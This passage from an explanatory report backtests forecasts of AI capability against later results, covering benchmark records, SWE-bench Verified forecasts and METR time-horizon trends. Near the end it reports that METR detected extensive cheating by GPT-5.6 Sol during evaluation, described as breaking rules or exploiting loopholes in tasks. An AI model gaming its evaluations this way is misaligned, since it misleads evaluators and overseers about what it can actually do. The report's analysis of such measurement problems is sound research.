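| GPQA | 34 | none | 36, 37 | 38 |
| MuSR | 44 | 51 | none | none |
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 45 | 52, 54 | 56 |

The test uses only about 17 records. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B set eight of them, so the six benchmarks are far from independent.

The no-change forecast for each record is the best score in the earlier groups. Its root mean squared error is about 0.07 when averaged over the groups that contain a record, and 0.11 when all 17 records are pooled. The pooled error is higher because the two MATH Lvl 5 records account for about 60% of the total squared error. The best of the six routes has an error of 0.082, which is between these figures, so the backtest doesn't establish that any route beats the no-change forecast.

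The test favours methods that forecast growth, because it scores only frontier models and drops any group without one. On MuSR, for example, no model in either of the last two groups beat the January 2024 record of 51%, so the test would not have penalised a method for forecasting steady gains.

One of the scores also looks wrong. Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on MATH Lvl 5 in these data, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B scores 38%. A grading error seems more likely than such a loss of ability, and it may have hidden a record score in the last group.

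### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in February 2025 for three benchmarks that test models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software problems, Cybench tests hacking skills, and RE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering on a scale where human experts score 1.

Scores depend on elicitation, the work of getting the best out of a model with tools, prompts and supporting software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up of three tools and at most 50 messages, and 62% with the best public set-up. The forecasters therefore made separate forecasts for simple and strong elicitation.

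| Benchmark | Elicitation | Best score they cite | Forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | simple | 34% | 54% |
| SWE-bench Verified | strong | 62% | 87% |
| Cybench | simple | 20% | 55% |
| Cybench | strong | not stated | 66% |
| RE-Bench | simple | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The 87% forecast is the easiest to score. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) presented that model as the best on SWE-bench Verified, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 80.9% SWE-bench, 30-Min Autonomy* (Cross, 2026) gives its score as 80.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 80%. The forecast was therefore about 6 points too high, or 0.66 doublings of the odds on the logit scale. A forecast of no change from 62% would have been 19 points too low, or 1.4 doublings.

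The forecast beat the no-change forecast out of sample, at a lead time of about 11 months. But this is a single outcome, and developers report scores from their own set-ups. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that use more computation on reasoning; in this case the forecast was too high.

Faulty problems in the benchmark may have limited the scores. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to vc.ru's *OpenAI перестала использовать бенчмарк SWE-bench*, a Russian news report. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the difficult problems it audited were faulty because their tests contained errors or rejected valid solutions. Epoch AI puts the audited group at 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every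 faulty one would score about 84%, which is below the forecast.

OpenAI also found that every model it checked had been trained on at least some of the problems or their solutions, which pushes scores up. The 80.9% therefore reflects memorization and faulty tests as well as ability, so a forecast closer to it wouldn't necessarily have been a better forecast of programming ability.

The other four forecasts are harder to score. Three assume simple elicitation, so checking them fairly requires a run with the same tools and limits, and no such run from around January 2026 seems to be public. The fourth, 66% on Cybench, is for the best public result under any set-up, and there seems to be no agreed record of that result for January 2026. The forecasts were ambitious, though. Going from 20% to 55% on Cybench in just over a year would raise the odds of success almost fivefold.

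Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models with strong elicitation would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Their central date was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, the interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033. That width appropriately reflects how little can be inferred from eight models' scores, but it also means that almost any outcome would be consistent with the forecast.

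### What saturation does to a test

SWE-bench Verified was close to its ceiling by the time the forecast came due. Near a ceiling, every method's errors shrink, including those of methods that understand nothing about progress. On a sigmoid, a small error δ in forecasting a model's ability produces an error in its score of about

α·p(1 − p)·δ,

where p is the score and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same mistake about ability therefore costs about five times as much in the middle of the curve as near the top.

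Errors measured in percentage points can hide a large difference between forecasts when scores are near 100%. If the true score is 95%, forecasts of 92% and 99% miss by 3 and 4 points, but by 0.7 and 2.4 on a base-2 logit scale.

Averaging errors over benchmarks hides differences between methods in the same way. Suppose two methods have errors of 10 and 15 points on a benchmark whose scores are still climbing. If the tester adds a saturated benchmark on which both have errors of 2 points, the average errors become 6 and 8.5, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5.

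On arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues found that many of the smaller models in their fitting data already had nearly perfect scores, which made it trivial to predict that larger models would too. They therefore cut the compute limit for the fitting data to a quarter of its usual value, so that the curve had to forecast the rise in scores.

The floor has the same effect. In the reconstructed test, the best score on MATH Lvl 5 stayed at 7% throughout the second group, so the no-change forecast had no error there. In the third group it was wrong by up to 31 points. If the test had ended a few months earlier, the forecast would have looked excellent.

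A tester can reduce these effects by measuring errors on the logit scale and by reporting results separately for benchmarks near the floor, near the ceiling and in between. The tester has to group the benchmarks by their scores at the forecast origin, because grouping them by their final scores would introduce hindsight.

Ho and colleagues avoid the ceiling by using their combined scale. They found that a straight line fitted up to September 2024 would have forecast slightly too low for the following year, because the reasoning models that followed improved faster. They chose an origin just before those models arrived to make the test hard for the trend line.

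A strict version of this test would also require recalculating every model's ability from only the scores available in September 2024, because the method estimates all abilities and difficulties together.

In simulations where abilities began to improve twice as fast, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also falsely detected a speed-up in an average of 38% of simulations without one.

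### Fixed models and newer questions

In all these tests, the benchmark stays the same while the models change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) instead keeps 19 open-source models fixed and tests them on questions from different years. Its 12 datasets include questions about news articles, patents, court cases and medical papers, each with a date. For example, a model might answer questions about the news of each year from 2007 to 2020. Its yearly accuracy forms a time series, and the task is to forecast its accuracy on the next year's questions.

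A benchmark score is usually the average over all the questions, whatever their age. Thomas and colleagues used this historical mean as their baseline and compared it with several forecasting methods, including the no-change forecast and Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points. The last column covers 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems.

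| Method | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

On the yearly data, the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest score, beat the historical mean by about a third. The linear trend did worse than the no-change forecast on the yearly data but better on the monthly data for the main datasets, where there are more values to estimate a slope from. On LiveCodeBench, the no-change forecast's advantage also held up when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's training data ended, so models having seen the older problems can't explain all of it.

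These results are about how quickly a measurement of one model goes out of date. They are not evidence that the next model's score will be close to the last one's. When the model is fixed, accuracy changes because the questions change, and it can rise or fall. GPT-5.6 was more accurate on newer news questions and less accurate at predicting citations in newer scientific papers. When new models are tested on a fixed benchmark, scores mostly rise, and a no-change forecast cannot predict that growth.

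The errors are also strongly shared between models. If the questions in one month are unusually hard, all 19 models do badly. On the monthly data for the main datasets, the no-change forecast beat the historical mean by 19.8%, but by only 3.3% after Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error common to all the models. The latest score is therefore useful for forecasting how well a model will do next month, but much less useful for choosing between models.

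## Tests on METR time horizons

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and developers have since released enough models to test it as a forecast. METR also ran its own check before publishing, but it worked backwards from recent models to older ones.

### A test that runs backwards

Kwa and colleagues first tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that take people a minute or more. Time horizons doubled about every six months, but the error bars were very wide because only two models came from 2023. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. To extend the series back in time, the team added 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds and tested GPT-2 and stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

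The team then compared the trend since 2023, without the short tasks, with the trend since 2019. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the doubling time was 191 days for the trend since 2023 and 212 days for the trend since 2019, and the team concluded that the recent trend "retrodicts the longer-term trend well". To retrodict is to work out an earlier value from later data. In a later version, which adds o3, the doubling times are 172 and 207 days, and the team wrote that the recent trend may be faster, though the difference is within the margin of error.

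The table extends three of these rates back from GPT-4's time horizon, originally estimated at 5.4 minutes, to the release of GPT-2 in February 2019. METR measured GPT-2's time horizon at about 2 seconds.

| Doubling time | Models behind it | Implied time horizon of GPT-2 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 days | 2023 to 2025, first version | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 |
| 172 days | 2023 to 2025, later version | 0.8 seconds | 1.3 |
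| 104 days | 2024 only, first version | 0.02 seconds | 7.0 |

The test rules out the 104-day doubling time for the years before 2023, but it can't distinguish between the two longer ones. Both imply a time horizon for GPT-2 between 0.5 and 3 seconds, and Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, wrote for METR in January 2026 that it doesn't matter which of those two values is right, because the slope comes out much the same. GPT-2 also couldn't run in the software METR used for the longer tasks, so METR scored it zero on all of them.

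The agreement is still some evidence that growth was roughly steady from 2019 to early 2025, because the old models did not influence the recent slope. It is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the researchers knew roughly how weak GPT-2 was and designed the short tasks so that such models could be measured. A backward test also can't detect a change that comes after the newest model, which is the change a forecaster worries about.

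The agreement disappeared in the next round of data. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, which excludes the 196 days for the full period. Extrapolating back from GPT-4's newer estimate of 3.5 minutes at the 131-day rate gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 0.08 seconds, too short by more than four doublings.

### The March 2025 trend as a forecast

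Kwa and colleagues forecast when models would reach a time horizon of one month, but their doubling times also imply a time horizon for any date. The natural starting point for this projection is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the paper, at 59 minutes. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later.

1. At one doubling every 212 days, 346 days allow 1.63 doublings.
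2. The forecast is 59 × 2^1.63, or about 183 minutes.
3. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes.
4. The error is log₂(719/183), or 1.98 doublings. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.9.

Starting the extrapolation from the January 2026 estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) gives a forecast of 186 minutes and almost the same error. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 171 to 249 days, and even the shortest doubling time in that range gives a forecast of only 240 minutes.

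The table shows how well the three rates in the March 2025 paper predicted the time horizons of five later models. The first four outcomes are METR's estimates on its original task set. Errors are in doublings, and a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Model | Outcome (minutes) | No change | 212 days | 191 days | 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
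| GPT-5 | 138 | 1.23 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 1.55 | 0.29 | 0.15 | −1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 3.61 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.87 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The seven-month trend had less than half the error of the no-change forecast, but its forecasts were always too low, and far too low at the longest lead time. The faster rate since 2023 did only slightly better. The 104-day rate did best on average and was close to the actual rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, when time horizons doubled about every 96 days.

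This is not a reason to credit METR with a successful forecast. Kwa and colleagues had called any extrapolation from the 2024 models "not robust" and based their main forecast on the long-run trend. They also published the extrapolation from the 2024 models, which put one-month tasks about two years earlier than the main forecast did. Picking the 104-day rate from the three now relies on hindsight, and all five outcomes come from a single forecast origin.

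The ranking also depended on when the test ended. In November 2025, METR first estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and described the result as "on-trend". At that point the 212-day rate had an average error of 0.39 doublings over three models, against 0.52 for the 104-day rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after OpenAI's model, and with it included, the 104-day rate had the lower average error.

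The first version of the paper gave a central estimate of late 2029 for one-month tasks, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Those dates have not arrived, but the forecast already looks too late. Even if growth fell back to one doubling every 212 days after Claude Opus 4.6, a model would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, around April 2028. Kwa and colleagues said that their interval left out future changes in the trend, which together with doubts about real-world tasks made up most of their uncertainty. They had also named a likely cause of faster growth: training models with reinforcement learning to carry out long sequences of actions.

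### Which estimates to score against

The last row of the table mixes data vintages. The forecast comes from the original task set, but METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 only on the newer one and revised that figure in March 2026. The time horizons of the 2025 models that METR re-estimated on the newer set rose by 7% to 55%. A 55% increase is 0.63 doublings, so the change of tasks could account for about a third of the forecast error.

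METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, the switch alone changed o3's time horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Both changes are too small to explain an error of two doublings. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, above the forecast of about three hours from a seven-month doubling time.

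A systematic error in task lengths is harder to rule out. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If METR's staff had overestimated those lengths fourfold, which nobody has shown, the seven-month forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been about right.

Using the January 2026 estimates for the earlier models raises the seven-month trend's error from 0.43 to 0.80 doublings for o3 and from 0.45 to 1.08 for GPT-5. The error rises only because the time-horizon estimates changed, since the forecast is the same.

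METR's January 2026 rates are a second set of published forecasts, because METR posted them a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. From Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, the three rates give these forecasts for 5 February 2026:

- 414 minutes at the full-period rate of 196 days;
- 471 minutes at the rate since 2023, 131 days;
- 566 minutes at the rate since 2024, 89 days.

All three forecasts were too low, by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 doublings. But all three are inside METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so this outcome is poor evidence about which rate is best.

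The full-period doubling time changed little despite a year of much faster growth, falling from 212 days in March 2025 to 196 in January 2026, partly because the models from 2019 to 2022 stay in the fit. METR did not measure those models again, so the 196-day figure combines old estimates for them with new ones for later models. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) still used the old pace as its headline in April 2026, while listing Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

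### Forecasts made by people

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Their median forecast for the best model at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The remaining gap is 0.13 doublings, or about four weeks of growth if the time horizon doubles every seven months, so the panel's forecast will probably be too low.

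The trend line would have done worse. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, and 80% horizons were doubling every 213 days on trend. Extending that trend gives about an hour for May 2026 and 2.2 hours for the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was already above the end-of-year figure in May.

According to Kwa and colleagues, an 80% time horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% one, so METR can keep measuring it for longer before running out of long tasks. But METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each model's results, and Kwa points out that a model which improves on its hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% time horizon because the curve becomes flatter. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% values are wrong by an order of magnitude. That is more than three doublings, far larger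 than the gap between the panel and the outcome.

METR staff also forecast the best 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 in an informal poll. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure, and the respondents thought there was only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Claude Mythos Preview's result of at least 16 hours roughly settles the lower threshold but not the higher one.

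### The measurement ceiling

An estimated time horizon is reliable when there are many tasks near that length and the model fails some of them. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, small changes in a few results can change the estimate substantially. METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a seven-month doubling time gives about 4 hours for that date, which is too low by at least 1.9 doublings. A 104-day doubling time gives 18 hours, which could be too high or too low because the measurement is only a lower bound.

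GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was harder still to score. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole, and reports that METR normally counts such attempts as failures. The table shows the results R&D World gives under each way of counting these attempts, and the errors of two trend forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 26 June 2026. The forecasts are 4.8 hours at the 212-day rate and 25 hours at the 104-day rate.

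| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Error of 212-day rate | Error of 104-day rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | over 5.8 | over 3.4 |

The forecast at the 104-day rate was too high by more than a factor of two or too low by more than a factor of ten, depending on the rule for handling cheating attempts. Leaving those attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95% interval for the result runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval spans almost ten doublings, or nearly six years of growth at the seven-month pace. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

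Dropping models that METR can't measure reliably biases a backtest. METR publishes a time horizon once it has an estimate it can stand behind, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The missing models are likely to be the strongest ones, so the published record will tend to understate growth and make slow forecasts look more accurate than they are. METR said in January 2026 that it was working on adding more long tasks, which would help. Kwa and colleagues wrote that such tasks are scarce because people need many hours to complete them and success often has to be graded by hand.

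### Equal doublings and equal progress

Scoring errors in doublings assumes that a doubling means the same thing at every length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's runs. METR assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. They replaced the straight line with a smooth curve f that can't decrease and that all the AI models share:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

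Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, α is the AI model's ability and β is a common slope. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has therefore improved little at tasks of any length, although its time horizon has grown by almost two doublings. The new curves changed the estimates most for six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

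However, most of this problem does not seem to affect METR's published numbers. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities α directly into minutes, without using f, and the result matched METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.996. They suggest that METR's straight-line method may be measuring general ability on these tasks instead of time horizons in the strict sense. If so, each doubling in METR's figures is a roughly equal step in ability, even if the values in minutes are wrong for the middle of the range.

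The flat stretch can't explain why the seven-month trend missed, either, because the starting value and every outcome in the test were above 30 minutes. The shape of f matters more for forecasts of the future. METR's tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line on longer ones. If f is flat again somewhere beyond a day, time horizons could jump without much progress, and if it is steep, real progress could look like a slowdown.

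### What METR and its critics take from the record

Kwa thinks the paper did well on the most important numbers, which he lists as a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a date of about 2030 for one-month tasks. In the same post, he says time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced 2.4-fold growth. His claim holds for the slope since 2019, which later data have barely changed, but that slope was much too low as a forecast of the following year.

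He is more cautious about single models because the usual error is a factor of two either way, so he sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The misses for o3 and GPT-5 are within this usual error, but the miss for Claude Opus 4.6 is not. He also expects growth eventually to become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do every task would have an infinite time horizon, but he says there is little data on how fast. In a timelines model by the AI Futures group, changing only the parameter for this effect can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

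The record so far does not support critics who expected a plateau, such as Ge and colleagues. Nguyen and Fithian call METR's evidence of rapid progress compelling.

Other criticisms concern what a time horizon means outside METR's tasks, and forecasting accuracy does not resolve them. Kwa himself notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded, although price should reflect the hours of work involved. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time humans needed for a task poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

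METR also found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. That gap is five to seven doublings, or three to four years at one doubling every seven months, so even a perfect forecast of METR's main series would be wrong about when models reach a given time horizon on visual computer tasks.
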